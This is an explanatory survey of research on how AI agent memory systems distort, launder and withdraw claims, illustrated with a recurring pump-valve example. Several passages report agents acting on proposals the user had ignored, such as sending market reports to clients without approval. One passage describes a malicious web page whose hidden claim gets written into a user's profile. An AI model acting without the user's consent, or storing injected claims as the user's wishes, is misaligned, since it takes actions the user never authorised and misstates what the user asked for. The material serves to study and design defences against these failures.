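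Storing a false memory or discarding a valid one can affect later answers. When Liu and Zhao replaced a model's correct memory with a distorted one, its failure rate on questions about the distorted detail rose by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing a valid memory raised the failure rate by 93 to nearly 100 points on questions that needed it. They chose questions whose answers depended on that one memory, so the effect on ordinary tasks should be smaller. A missing memory is probably less dangerous than a false one, because the agent can notice that it lacks the information and look it up.

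### Rewriting the rewritten version

Memory systems merge related records, shorten them and rewrite them as new material arrives. Liu and Zhao followed records through the first extraction and four later rounds of these revisions. They counted changes to an event's recorded time and to its status as planned, uncertain or completed.

| Model writing the records | Type of change | At extraction | By round 4 |
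|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Planned, uncertain or completed | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | Timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Planned, uncertain or completed | 12.0% | 92.6% |

If each rewrite introduced timing errors independently at Gemma's initial rate and repaired none, about 36% of the records would be wrong after the extraction and four rounds. The measured figure is nearly twice that, but the set of records, the writers' settings and the number of citations also differed between rounds. A record from round 4 may combine more events than a new one, which gives it more chances to be wrong. Liu and Zhao present the trend as descriptive, so it isn't evidence that rewriting alone caused the increase.

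It makes sense that errors accumulate when each rewrite starts from the previous version. Once a rewrite has dropped "planned", the word is missing from the text the next one starts from. If the system worked from the original conversation each time, each version would have only the errors of a single rewrite, or 8.4% at Gemma's initial rate. This requires keeping the original, which many systems discard to save space.

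### Ignored proposals become agreements

A record can also keep its content but lose its status, such as whether the user agreed to a proposal. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studies this in personal assistants. In one scenario, an assistant offers to accept all future invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version the user agrees, and in the other the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept in the first version and ask the user first in the second.

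The researchers built 160 such scenarios into invented histories of 18 conversations each. They then ran two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with two models each, and examined what the agents had stored. Not every ignored proposal stayed in memory, but nearly all those that did had become confirmed information or facts about the user. The last column multiplies the other two:

| Agent and model | Ignored proposals kept | Kept ones recorded as confirmed | Share of all ignored proposals |
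|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 98% | 40% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 22% | 86% | 19% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 29% | 100% | 29% |

The range of 86% to 100% therefore applies only to the proposals that the agents kept. OpenJarvis's figures are high partly because it extracts facts about the user one turn at a time and has no explicit way to record whether the user agreed. When a user had accepted a proposal only for certain situations, OpenJarvis kept that restriction in at most 11% of the stored records, and Hermes kept it in 59% to 73%.

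Sometimes the memory system invents evidence that the user agreed. In one case, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when her passport expired. The memory program LangMem recorded that she preferred author-narrated audiobooks and cited, as an example, that she had chosen one. All four models tested then followed this supposed preference without asking her.

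The same thing could happen with the pump. The system tells an engineer that it will assume nobody has fitted a valve, and she replies with a question about something else. If the memory record then reads "Engineer confirmed: no valve fitted", the weakest premise behind D1 (this pump has no shut-off valve) will look like testimony from someone who has seen the pump.

Agents also ignore status they have access to, so better storage solves only part of the problem. Even with the complete conversation history, the four models handled both versions of a scenario correctly in only 3% to 14% of pairs. In one case, an assistant had proposed sending market reports to clients without approval, and the user had ignored the proposal. All four models later sent a report without asking, even though they had the whole exchange.

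Explicitly labeling whether the user accepted each past proposal helps more than supplying the raw conversation. Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek, with its reasoning mode on, an accurate list of past proposals, and it handled 7% of the pairs correctly. When they added the labels, it handled 73% correctly. With reasoning off, the labels raised the figure from 4% to 43%. In one setup, supplying proposals without labels raised the rate at which Qwen carried out ignored proposals from 26% to 53%.

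The right label isn't always clear. In a sample of real conversations with ChatGPT, the researchers found 395 proposals by the assistant about how it would proceed. Users explicitly accepted only 7% without conditions and ignored 24%. In 41% of cases they carried on with the proposed activity, which may mean that they accepted the proposal for the moment but not as a standing arrangement. Labeling those proposals "accepted" is itself an inference, and the system should store it as one.

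### One model's opinion filed as an observation

An inference can also come to be treated as an observation when a tool returns it. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes agents that ask other language models for advice. Many agent programs treat whatever a tool returns as an observation. This is reasonable for a database query or a sensor reading, but some tools just call another model. In the paper's example, an agent calls a "risk expert", the second model replies "High risk", and the program adds the reply to the agent's observations.

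Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering*. A claim with weak grounds passes through an interface and is then treated as well supported, although nobody has made a new observation or applied a validated rule of inference. In the pump example, a tool called "valve expert" might reply that the pump has no valve. If that tool is a language model with the same three documents, its reply contains no new information about the pump, but the agent's log may list it next to readings from real instruments.

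They also present a theorem that circular justification is inevitable, given three assumptions:

1. The program treats the agent's claims and the tools' outputs as interchangeable claims of one type.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. Claims written by a language model can influence which other claims the program accepts.

In Romanchuk and Bondar's argument, the agent makes a claim, *p*₁, and sends it to a second model through a tool. The model's reply, *p*₂, counts as an observation under the second assumption and helps determine the status of *p*₁ under the third. Both claims are of the same type and come from the same kind of process, so Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that such claims license themselves.

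These assumptions don't have to hold in real systems. A program can record that "valve expert" is a language model and handle its replies differently from sensor readings. Romanchuk and Bondar accept this and limit the theorem to designs that don't make the distinction. They propose three classes of tool: observers, which report on the outside world; computations, which transform existing observations by fixed rules; and generators, which produce new claims. A generator's output could never count as an observation. The theorem is therefore a warning about a common design choice, and "inevitable" is too strong a word because a type label can prevent the problem.

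The step to circularity is also questionable, because two claims can be of the same type without one resting on the other. The maker's bulletin and D1 are both claims about pumps, but supporting the second with the first isn't circular. The reasoning is circular only if *p*₂ has no support except *p*₁. This happens if the second model accepts whatever it receives, but not if it checks *p*₁ against the documents and would have flagged a mistake.

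A second model's check can therefore be evidence if the model accepts right claims at a higher rate (*a*) than wrong ones (*b*). With Qwen's rates from the most thorough setting in DerivAudit, approval is very weak evidence, multiplying the odds that a claim is right by only 0.907/0.769, or about 1.2. A verifier that accepted fewer wrong claims would provide stronger evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a better model can't help, but this follows from their definition of stronger grounds, which counts only new observations and externally validated rules.

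Part of their argument still holds, because somebody has to measure *a* and *b* on cases where the right answer is known independently, so the checks must eventually depend on evidence from the outside world. High average accuracy also doesn't help with a question the verifier has no way to answer, such as whether a mechanic fitted a valve in 2019. The system could still truthfully record the reply as "a second model, given A, B and C, judged that the pump has no valve".

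### Keeping the evidence separate from the memory

The simplest remedy is to keep the original material and treat every memory record as an index entry that points back to it. *Eywa*, a memory system by Joshi (2026), works this way. It first stores each user message unchanged. Simple programs that don't use a language model then mark names, dates, amounts and other exact details. A language model proposes facts to remember only after these steps.

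Each proposed fact must pass four tests. Its words must overlap sufficiently with the source, exact values such as dates must match, its subject must appear in the source or among the known names, and it must preserve any negation or uncertainty. Facts that pass become revisable "beliefs" linked to the stored messages. If a belief is wrong, a person or a later program can return to the message and extract the fact again.

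In an audit, these tests rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly because the facts overlapped too little with the source or contained invented values. Joshi doesn't report how many of the accepted facts were wrong, so the audit doesn't show how well the tests work. They would probably reject a record that changed a date, but they would be less likely to reject the one about four months of violin lessons, because its subject, instrument and duration all appear in the conversation.

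*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that also keeps raw sources separate from what a model derives from them. Every item in its memory has a creation time, a link to its evidence and one of five origin labels, including one for inferences. New information doesn't overwrite old, so a correction and the claim it replaced both stay available. Fixed rules build a separate section of lasting facts about the user from the user's own notes, so no model can reword those facts as they are stored.

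Agent Zero Memory also has a *citation lock*, which allows an answer to cite only items that the model opened. If the model can't find enough support, it is supposed to decline to answer. Zhu and Wu claim too much when they write that this structurally excludes fabrication. An opened record may not support the answer, just as a working link in a research report may not support the claim that cites it. The model could also correctly cite a stored inference that was wrong from the start.

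Both systems score well on tests of memory for long conversations. On LoCoMo, Joshi reports 90.19% for Eywa, and Zhu and Wu report 93.60% for their system, which also scored 95.60% on LongMemEval. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the two LoCoMo scores come from different models and scoring setups. Neither paper isolates the effect of keeping evidence separate from inference. Zhu and Wu removed only parts of the search function, which lowered the LongMemEval score by one to two points, and they left removing the other components to later work.

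High scores on such tests also don't show that a system tracks the status of what it stores, because a question about what someone said has the same answer whether or not the user agreed to it. Chen and colleagues found that the memory system MemOS scored 75% on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts but, with the same model, handled ignored and accepted proposals correctly in only 11% of pairs.

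Joshi's results do support the weaker claim that the quality of the records matters. Qwen3 32B answered 69% of LoCoMo questions correctly from records it had written itself, and 80% from records written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Keeping the originals also makes failures easier to trace. In 27 of Eywa's 59 remaining failures on LongMemEval, its search had not retrieved the needed fact, and in 12 the model had never extracted it.

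### Rules for gaining status

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, add rules for what a stored claim may become. Their system assigns each claim one of nine roles in three groups:

| Group | Roles |
|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event; attributed report |
| Derived | Deterministic derivation; interpretation of memory; recorded belief |
| Unverified | Model's prior knowledge; unverified retrieval; probable interpretation; hypothesis |

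A claim can change its role only by *promotion*, which creates a new entry with links to everything it depends on and leaves the old entry unchanged. For example, a claim the model learned in training may become a hypothesis. A claim that depends directly on an unverified entry cannot become a grounded entry. An authenticated message from a person can ground an attributed report, which records what that person wrote, but it cannot ground an observed event.

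For the pump, "nobody fitted a valve later" would start as a hypothesis, and rewriting it could not turn it into an observation. If a mechanic looked at the pump and sent a message, the system would store the message as an attributed report. That report would be a new starting point and would not change the status of the hypothesis.

Before the agent makes a statement about itself, the user or their relationship, a final check looks for current, accepted evidence and confirms that the recipient is allowed to see the information. This is meant for cases such as a malicious web page that contains a hidden claim that the user wants her data made public. Without the check, an agent might summarise the page into the user's profile and later tell her that she had asked to make her data public.

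He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases that they wrote by hand. In 19 of them, the agent could have made an unsafe statement, and the rules let none through without qualification. They also allowed all five well-supported statements. A comparison rule that checked only source labels let 18 of the 19 unsafe statements through. Because the cases came in structured form, the test shows only that the program follows its own rules. The harder part, having a language model assign the right roles to ordinary conversations, was not tested. He and Yu describe a test of the whole system but have not yet run it.

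A simpler design by Chen and colleagues has better evidence behind it, because they measured what agents did with it. Their *Grounding Layer* keeps a ledger of arrangements, recording who proposed each one, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation is the evidence for it. Before the agent does anything with consequences, such as sending a message, a program applies fixed rules to the ledger, and a second check searches the original conversation for anything missing from the ledger.

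With LangMem as the memory system, the share of proposal pairs that DeepSeek handled correctly rose from 17% to 36%, and Qwen's rose from 21% to 51%. Actions the user had not authorised fell from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. The correct share rose in all ten combinations of model and memory system tested, but never above 56%.

Part of the improvement comes from checking before acting, which doesn't require a ledger. In a comparison using MemOS, Chen and colleagues gave the agents the same rules and access to the conversation, but no ledger. DeepSeek handled 27% of the pairs correctly without the ledger and 44% with it. Qwen handled 36% without it and 41% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A system with limited resources could sensibly start by checking the original conversation before important actions.

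### When a system's output returns as a source

All these remedies depend on a system recognising its own inferences, which becomes difficult once it has published them. Suppose the system writes a public report stating that the pump has no valve, and a trade website repeats the claim without naming its source. Months later the system finds the page in a web search and takes a base claim from it, so D1 now seems to have outside confirmation.

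The ban on loops in a derivation graph doesn't catch this. The graph has arrows from A and B to D1, and from the new web page to a new copy of D1. It has no arrow from the old D1 through the report to the web page, because that step happened outside the system, so the page appears in the graph as an original source.

The effect on confidence can be large. D1 started at a probability of about 0.88. If the system treats the page as an independent source that is right 95% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of 19 and the probability becomes 0.993. If it then publishes an updated report, finds another copy and counts it the same way, the probability reaches 0.9996. Nobody has looked at the pump in the meantime, so the chance that a mechanic fitted a valve has not changed.

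A similar loop can form within one company. In Agent Zero Memory, an agent can store what it learned during a task in a shared memory, where every other agent can find it. If ten agents then write reports based on one mistaken lesson, an eleventh may count the reports as ten separate sources. DerivAudit's rule of not counting earlier memory records as independent evidence would prevent this, as long as the reports still link to the lesson.

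He and Yu define a general test for such false agreement. It traces two claims back to their *roots*, the original sources from which each ultimately comes. Claims *u* and *v* count as independent only if both have recognised roots and share none:

Roots(*u*) ∩ Roots(*v*) = ∅.

This works well for copies inside the system. Two summaries of the maker's bulletin both have B as their root, so they count as one source. It fails for the trade website if the system accepts the page as a new root, because the record then doesn't connect the page to A and B. The rules give some protection, since a page the system has only retrieved starts as unverified.

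The system can spot such copying more easily if it keeps a dated archive of everything it publishes and compares new pages with that archive, although it may miss a thoroughly reworded report. A simpler test is to check the page's date. A page from before the system first published D1 can't be a copy of it, provided the date is genuine and nobody has edited the page since. A later page shouldn't raise confidence in D1 unless it leads to independent evidence, such as a photograph of the pump or a mechanic's inspection.

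## Withdrawing conclusions when a source fails

A system has to become less confident in a conclusion when something it relied on to reach that conclusion fails. Suppose the maker retracts its bulletin (B) because it can no longer find the factory records that supported it. D1 (this pump has no shut-off valve) has lost a premise, and D2 (the operator must inspect this pump every year) depends on D1.

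In deduction, a new premise never removes a conclusion. Whatever follows from A and B also follows from A, B and any further facts. But most practical reasoning uses assumptions that are accepted only until something contradicts them. Logicians call this kind of reasoning *non-monotonic*. For example, the system accepted V, the premise that nobody fitted a valve later, because it had found no sign of a valve. An invoice for fitting one adds a fact to the store, but the system then has to withdraw V, D1 and D2.

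### Losing support and being wrong

A photograph of a valve on the pump is evidence that D1 is false. The retraction is not, because the maker hasn't claimed that the pump has a valve. The maker has only withdrawn a reason for thinking that the pump doesn't have one. In the philosopher John Pollock's terms, the photograph is a rebutting defeater and the retraction is an undercutting defeater. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, likewise warns against confusing a lack of belief in a claim with belief in its negation.

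After the retraction, the system should therefore *withdraw* D1, which means returning it to "not established". Marking D1 as false would in effect record that the pump has a valve. The operator could then conclude that the safety rule doesn't apply and stop inspecting, although there is no evidence of a valve.

Whether a second source can still support a claim also depends on why the first was retracted. The service firm's independent bulletin, B′, makes the same claim as B. If the maker has merely lost its records, B′ still supports the claim, but if the maker announces that old T-40s did leave the factory with valves, that casts doubt on B′ too.

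### A justification for every belief

In the late 1970s Jon Doyle, then a student at MIT, developed a program for this kind of bookkeeping. He published a short summary, *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977), and a full article in 1979. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes the program as an independent module that maintains beliefs for other problem-solving programs. The problem solver draws the inferences, and the *truth maintenance system* (TMS) stores each one with its justification.

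Every claim is either *in* (currently believed) or *out* (not currently believed). A justification can require some claims to be in and others to be out. For the pump, with W standing for "someone fitted a valve later", the store would contain:

| Claim | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Nothing (accepted as premises) | Nothing |
| V | Nothing | W |
| D1 | A, B, V | Nothing |
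| D2 | D1, C | Nothing |

The lecture notes *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* set out what the program does when a claim gains a justification. A retraction calls for much the same steps:

1. Remove B's justification and list everything that depends on B, here D1 and D2.
2. Mark B, D1 and D2 as undecided.
3. Look for a justification for each that doesn't rest on an undecided claim, and mark the claim out if there is none.

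B, D1 and D2 go out, while A, C and V stay in. If the store also contains B′, D1 has a second justification, from A, B′ and V. The program finds this justification in the third step, so D1 and D2 stay in.

The second step, marking claims as undecided, prevents claims from supporting each other in a loop, as could happen through the maintenance schedule. Suppose the store also has a justification for D1 based on the yearly inspection list, which the system compiled from D2. Without the second step, D1 and D2 could keep each other accepted after B was withdrawn.

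If the maker finds its records and reinstates B, the old justifications become valid again, so the problem solver doesn't have to repeat the inferences. The invoice, by contrast, brings W in, which puts V out, and D1 and D2 go out with it.

A photograph of the valve contradicts D1, so the store now holds both D1 and its negation. The TMS follows the justifications back to an assumption it can give up. V is the only claim here that depends on something being out, so the program brings W in and leaves the plant record and the bulletin alone. That is sensible for this pump, but it would be wrong if the photograph showed a different pump.

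### Several sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's design keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. This was a handicap for de Kleer, who worked on finding faults in electronic circuits. His program assumed that every component worked and predicted the measurements. If a measurement contradicted a prediction, the program inferred that at least one component was faulty. To choose the next measurement, it had to compare several incompatible possibilities.

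His *assumption-based* TMS labels every claim with the minimal sets of assumptions under which it holds. If all the sources and V count as assumptions, the labels are:

| Claim | Label with B only | Label with B and B′ |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | {A, B, V} | {A, B, V} or {A, B′, V} |
| D2 | {A, B, C, V} | {A, B, C, V} or {A, B′, C, V} |

These sets match the terms of a provenance polynomial. When the maker retracts B, the program looks for a set without B instead of working through the consequences. In the first column, D1 and D2 have no such set, so they no longer hold. In the second, each has one, so both still hold.

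Contradictions are also less disruptive. Let P be the assumption that the photograph shows this pump. The program records {A, B, V, P} and {A, B′, V, P} as *nogoods*, combinations whose members can't all be true. It doesn't have to choose which member of each to reject. D1 still holds for someone who doubts the photograph, and conclusions about other equipment are unaffected.

The labels can get very large. If a conclusion needs ten premises and each has two alternative sources, its label contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets, though Doyle's system would need only 21 justifications. Provan (1988) shows that computing the minimal sets takes time exponential in the number of assumptions in almost all cases.

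### Revision without stored reasons

Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, contrasts this *foundations* approach, in which an agent holds a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it, with a *coherence* approach. The best-known coherence theory, AGM (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), describes how to add a belief to a set, or remove one, while changing as little else as possible. The set includes all the logical consequences of its beliefs. The agent needs no record of how it reached each belief, and chooses which to give up by ranking how reluctant it would be to lose them.

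In the pump example, this could leave D1 in the store after B is removed, because D1 is still consistent with everything else there and keeping it makes the change smaller. The system removes D1 only if the ranking requires it. Critics also object to the theory's *recovery* postulate, which implies that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost with it. Suppose the system believes that the pump has a brass valve, then gives up the belief that it has any valve. If a mechanic later reports a valve of some kind, recovery makes the system believe again that the valve is brass.

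*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* addresses a question Doyle left open, with a proof that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. The reasons are still needed in practice, since a ranking that always removed D1 along with B would have to encode the same dependency. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further and argue that no account based only on beliefs and their logical relations can work, because revision depends on the arguments behind the beliefs. Because documents fail one at a time, storing reasons seems the better choice for a system that reads them.

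The early systems relied on the problem solver to supply every justification in an exact form, which a program applying formal rules can do. They couldn't handle ordinary text. A maintenance report, for example, doesn't list the premises of its conclusions, and it may refer to one pump in three ways. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, add that classical databases assume fixed field names, a writer that makes no mistakes and a reader that can scan the whole store. An agent based on a language model has none of these. But a language model can read a document and write down what a conclusion rests on, at least some of the time.

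### A revoked key and an old verdict

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) test this with assistants that publish software and remember which items have passed verification. In one simulated history, a user pastes a list of components in which the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which is signed with the key onyx v4. All three pass the assistant's checks. In session 23 the user mentions in passing that onyx v4 has been revoked, and in session 29 the user asks the assistant to publish grouse v2.

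Every record in the assistant's memory was true when written. A search for records that match the request returns about ten, including the old verdict on grouse but nothing about onyx, so the assistant publishes a library that would now fail.

The notice about the key names only the key, and the request names only the library. When the notice arrives, the program that updates the memory receives only about ten old records, which may not include the library's. A cleverer reader can't solve this, because two stores that differ only in whether onyx has failed could give the assistant the same ten records. The assistant would then have no basis for deciding differently, and either publishing or holding back would be wrong in one of the two cases. It can avoid the mistake only by checking the library again, which is the work the memory was supposed to save.

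The chain is easy to see at the start, however, because the component list is in the same conversation as the verdict. Wang and colleagues' program, Tether, has the model write it down then. Each stored verdict gets one extra field, *derived_from*, which lists the exact versions the verdict rests on. Before the assistant reads its memory, an ordinary program does the following:

1. It marks a version as bad if its own verdict is "failed" or "unsettled", or if the store mentions a higher version of the same object.
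2. It follows the derived_from links from every passing verdict, through any number of steps and across the whole store.
3. If a path reaches a bad version, it shows the verdict to the assistant as "unsettled".

This takes about 0.07 milliseconds per request and requires no calls to a language model. The assistant sees only that grouse v2 no longer has a passing verdict, so it checks again. It doesn't see the links.

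"Unsettled" is the right status because the library may still work, for instance if a new version of a component is harmless. Tether recalculates the status at every reading and never saves it. When the researchers had it saved, the assistant published more failing objects (2.0% compared with 0.3%), and models that later updated the memory changed 53 of the saved "unsettled" verdicts back to "passed".

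Tether is cruder than Doyle's system in that it treats everything on the derived_from list as necessary. This suits software, where a library needs all its components. But if D1's list contained A, B and B′, retracting B would withdraw D1 even though B′ was enough, which would lead to an unnecessary check.

### Results on Fallout

Fallout, the accompanying benchmark, generates histories of software, research and manufacturing projects in which objects depend on one another. A model that isn't told what the test is about plays the user. An agent without memory records each history once, so every memory system under test works from the same conversations. Failures appear at least five sessions after the verdicts they undermine. The verification tool reports only whether an object passes, without giving a reason.

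The main test had 60 invented worlds and 2,903 decisions about whether to publish something. The assistant's instructions were to reuse what its memory established and check the rest:

| Memory | Failing objects published when the failure was upstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Separate facts, whole store visible | 25.4% | 0.30 |
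| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Flush all verdicts after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

"Separate facts" is Tether without the links, so the drop from 62% to 0.3% (844 to 4 of 1,364 objects) is a fair measure of what the links add. Tether needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything.

With separate facts, the assistant published 55% of failing objects one step from the failure and 71% of those three or more steps away. Showing it the failure wasn't enough to prevent this. Among outdated verdicts that it accepted or rejected without a check, it published 645 of 657 objects when its ten or so records didn't mention the failed component, and 199 of 318 when they did. Showing it the whole store made the memory text eight times as long and left a quarter of the failing objects undetected.

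Mem0, which extracts facts and updates them, saved many checks but was unsafe. A-Mem, which links related notes, and Graphiti, which records when facts stop being valid, look much safer, but mainly because the assistant didn't rely on them and rechecked most objects even before anything had failed. A-Mem's text named the failed component for over 99% of the affected objects. In a harder version of the test, the assistant had to publish any object its memory showed as passing, without checking it. It published 37% of failing objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether. Graphiti marks a fact as outdated when a newer one contradicts it, but a revoked key doesn't contradict a passing verdict on a library.

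Discarding every verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. The failures in Fallout come late and close together, which favors this method. In a system where failures are reported every week, it would soon amount to checking everything.

### Links that nobody recorded

In the main test, the dependencies and the request for a verdict came in the same message, and the model recorded 99.8% of the links. Wang and colleagues also put them in separate sessions:

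| When the user stated the dependencies | Links recorded | Failing objects published |
|---|---|---|
| Same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| Earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| Later session | 66% | 22.1% |

The assistant published only one of 370 failing objects when the recorded chain was complete, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Longer chains are more vulnerable to missing links, and losing 10% of the links at random breaks 27% of three-step chains. A-Mem and Graphiti were safer than Tether in the two harder conditions, but they checked nearly everything.

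Weaker models also recorded less. Tether's rate rose to 11% when Qwen3.5-27B wrote the memory and made the decisions, and to 30% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Without links, the rates were 84% and 78%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed to record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, and links can't help when a failure isn't in the store. With that model, Tether also did worse than separate facts on objects that had themselves failed (24% published, against 9%).

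A replay of 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language showed the same weakness. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, Tether published none of the affected dependents, while the system that stored separate facts published 62%. When the user mentioned the advisory only in passing, both systems published about two thirds of the directly affected versions. Tether still caught the dependents, but only because of a rule triggered by an existing mention in the store of a newer version of the faulty module. Without that rule, it published 54% of them.

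In the main test, the rule about newer versions withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts on objects that were still fine. A passing recheck doesn't clear the flag, so the assistant may check the same object repeatedly.

The results are encouraging for research reports but only partly relevant. Every dependency in Fallout appears in the text, so a model that records only stated dependencies does well on it but would miss an unstated premise such as V. Fallout also has a tool that settles any doubtful verdict with one call, whereas someone may have to reread the sources or visit the plant to settle a withdrawn claim in a report.

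### Going back to an earlier value

Retracting a claim sometimes requires restoring an older one. In Qin and Lu's example, an assistant's memory records that a client's budget is $30,000, then that it has risen to $50,000. A week later, the user retracts the second figure as a mistake. The assistant can't recover the first figure if its memory overwrote it, and if the memory kept both as unlinked notes, it has no record of which replaced which.

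Their system, P-Mem, keeps every value and links each one to the value it superseded. A model classifies new information by what it does to the current value:

- It can replace the value as outdated or as wrong.
- It can retract the value, which reinstates its predecessor.
- It can add a competing value without choosing between them, or settle such a conflict later.
- It can simply add support.

In 140 simulated cases, a false report gave a new location for an object, and a later message retracted the report without repeating the original location. P-Mem recovered the original location in every case, while the same system without the old values never did. Graphiti also never recovered it, even though it had kept the old value in every case, because it has no operation for making an invalidated fact current again.

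The results on natural conversations were worse. On 78 questions about changed facts, a small model was right 53% of the time using only the stored values, compared with 69% using the retrieved messages. The model writing the memory missed changes that users mentioned in passing, such as a figure that rose from $350,000 to $400,000 in a remark about looking forward to owning a home. It also stored one fact under several names, so an old value could remain beside the new one.

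A different version of P-Mem did reduce outdated answers, from 24% to 11%, by dropping any retrieved message that a later one had replaced. But a model identified the replaced messages after receiving each question, so the improvement isn't evidence that the stored links help.

P-Mem tracks successive values of one fact, while Tether traces a failure from one fact to another. The pump example requires both capabilities. Suppose a second edition of the bulletin changes "built before 2017" to "built before 2014". The bulletin no longer covers the 2015 pump, so D1 loses its support. If the maker then retracts the second edition, P-Mem would reinstate the first, but it has no link from the bulletin to D1 that would prompt the system to reconsider D1. Reinstating the first edition is also a guess, since the maker may no longer trust either edition.

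A false retraction is more dangerous in a system like P-Mem than in Tether. Qin and Lu acknowledge that P-Mem doesn't weigh a source's authority, so an untrusted message can replace a trusted value. In Tether, a false report of a failure mostly leads to extra checks.

### When support weakens without failing

Doyle's and de Kleer's systems treat support as either present or absent. If confidence is 0.98 in A, 0.95 in V, and 0.95 in each of two independent bulletins that agree, the probability that D1's derivation is sound is about 0.93. Without bulletin B, it falls to 0.88. A TMS would keep D1 in throughout, but a system that required 0.9 for admission would now have to withdraw it. Such a system therefore has to recalculate D1 and everything built on it even when an alternative derivation survives.

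The system also has to decide what the retraction indicates about the claim. If makers withdraw such bulletins equally often whether the claim is true or false, D1 stays at 0.88. If they withdraw them twice as often when the claim is false, the odds from B′ drop from 19:1 to 9.5:1, and D1 falls to about 0.84. When the notice gives no reason, the system has to guess this ratio.

A low score can make an unsupported conclusion look false. In the ARES example, a step with a missing premise scored 0.1. If B fails and there is no B′, D1 also drops to 0.1, which could be misread as a 90% chance that the pump has a valve. The score means only that the remaining premises give little reason to believe D1. If half of all old T-40s lack a valve, the probability that this pump lacks one is about one half. A system that stores scores should therefore keep "unsettled" as a separate status.

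### Conclusions that have already left the system

After D1 is withdrawn from the store, it still appears in a report that the operator read last month. Fallout scores whether an agent publishes an object that is failing at the time, so it doesn't test whether the agent retracts one that fails only after publication.

Scientific retractions resemble the revoked key. A journal's notice identifies the retracted paper but doesn't list the reviews that cite it or the conclusions drawn from those reviews. An agent that saved a claim from the paper two years ago won't see the notice unless it looks up the paper again, which it should do before reusing the claim in anything important. It should also record which premises each published report depends on, so that when a premise fails, the agent can list the reports to correct.

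The correction depends on whether the report was wrong when the system wrote it. If a mechanic fits a valve tomorrow, last month's report was right at the time and only needs a date. But if the invoice shows that a mechanic fitted one in 2019, the report was wrong from the start.

The system should also keep D1 on record as withdrawn instead of deleting it. The trade website that copied D1 may never correct its copy, and a system with no record of the old claim could find it there and treat it as new information.

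Withdrawing a conclusion doesn't always mean reversing the action based on it. If the operator scheduled yearly inspections because of D2, it makes sense to continue them until someone has looked at the pump. But if the operator skipped inspections because the system concluded that the pump had a valve, and that conclusion has lost its support, someone should inspect the pump straight away.

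## How accurate source-linked research reports are

A complete research system takes claims from sources, combines them, stores the results and writes them up, often in one run of several hours. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) identifies reconciling sources, rather than looking up scattered facts, as the main difficulty. An error at any stage can reach the finished text, where the reader sees only a sentence and a link.

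### Kosmos and its audit

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, which the company Edison Scientific presented in November 2025. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, with some agents analysing the data and others searching the literature. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a *structured world model*, a shared record that it uses to choose the next tasks. A run can last 12 hours and includes, on average, about 200 agent tasks, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

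Kosmos then writes up its discoveries. Every statement links to a paper or to a notebook, a file that contains an analysis with its code and results.

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The paper gives percentages, and only one set of counts fits them:

| Kind of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
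|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

Synthesis statements, which interpret or combine findings, did worst. If the kind of statement made no difference, a result this poor would occur by chance only about one time in 60. But that calculation treats the statements as independent, and they came from only three reports, so one misread finding could have made several of them inaccurate.

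The experts also judged the three kinds of statement by different rules. They checked data statements by running their own analysis, and literature statements by searching for papers. For synthesis statements, they were instructed to assume that the surrounding findings were correct and to judge only whether the inference was reasonable. The 57.9% therefore measures only the inference step, like the score for D1 (this pump has no shut-off valve) given A and B. If a synthesis rests on one data finding, and such findings are right 85.5% of the time, the finding is correct and the inference reasonable only about half the time.

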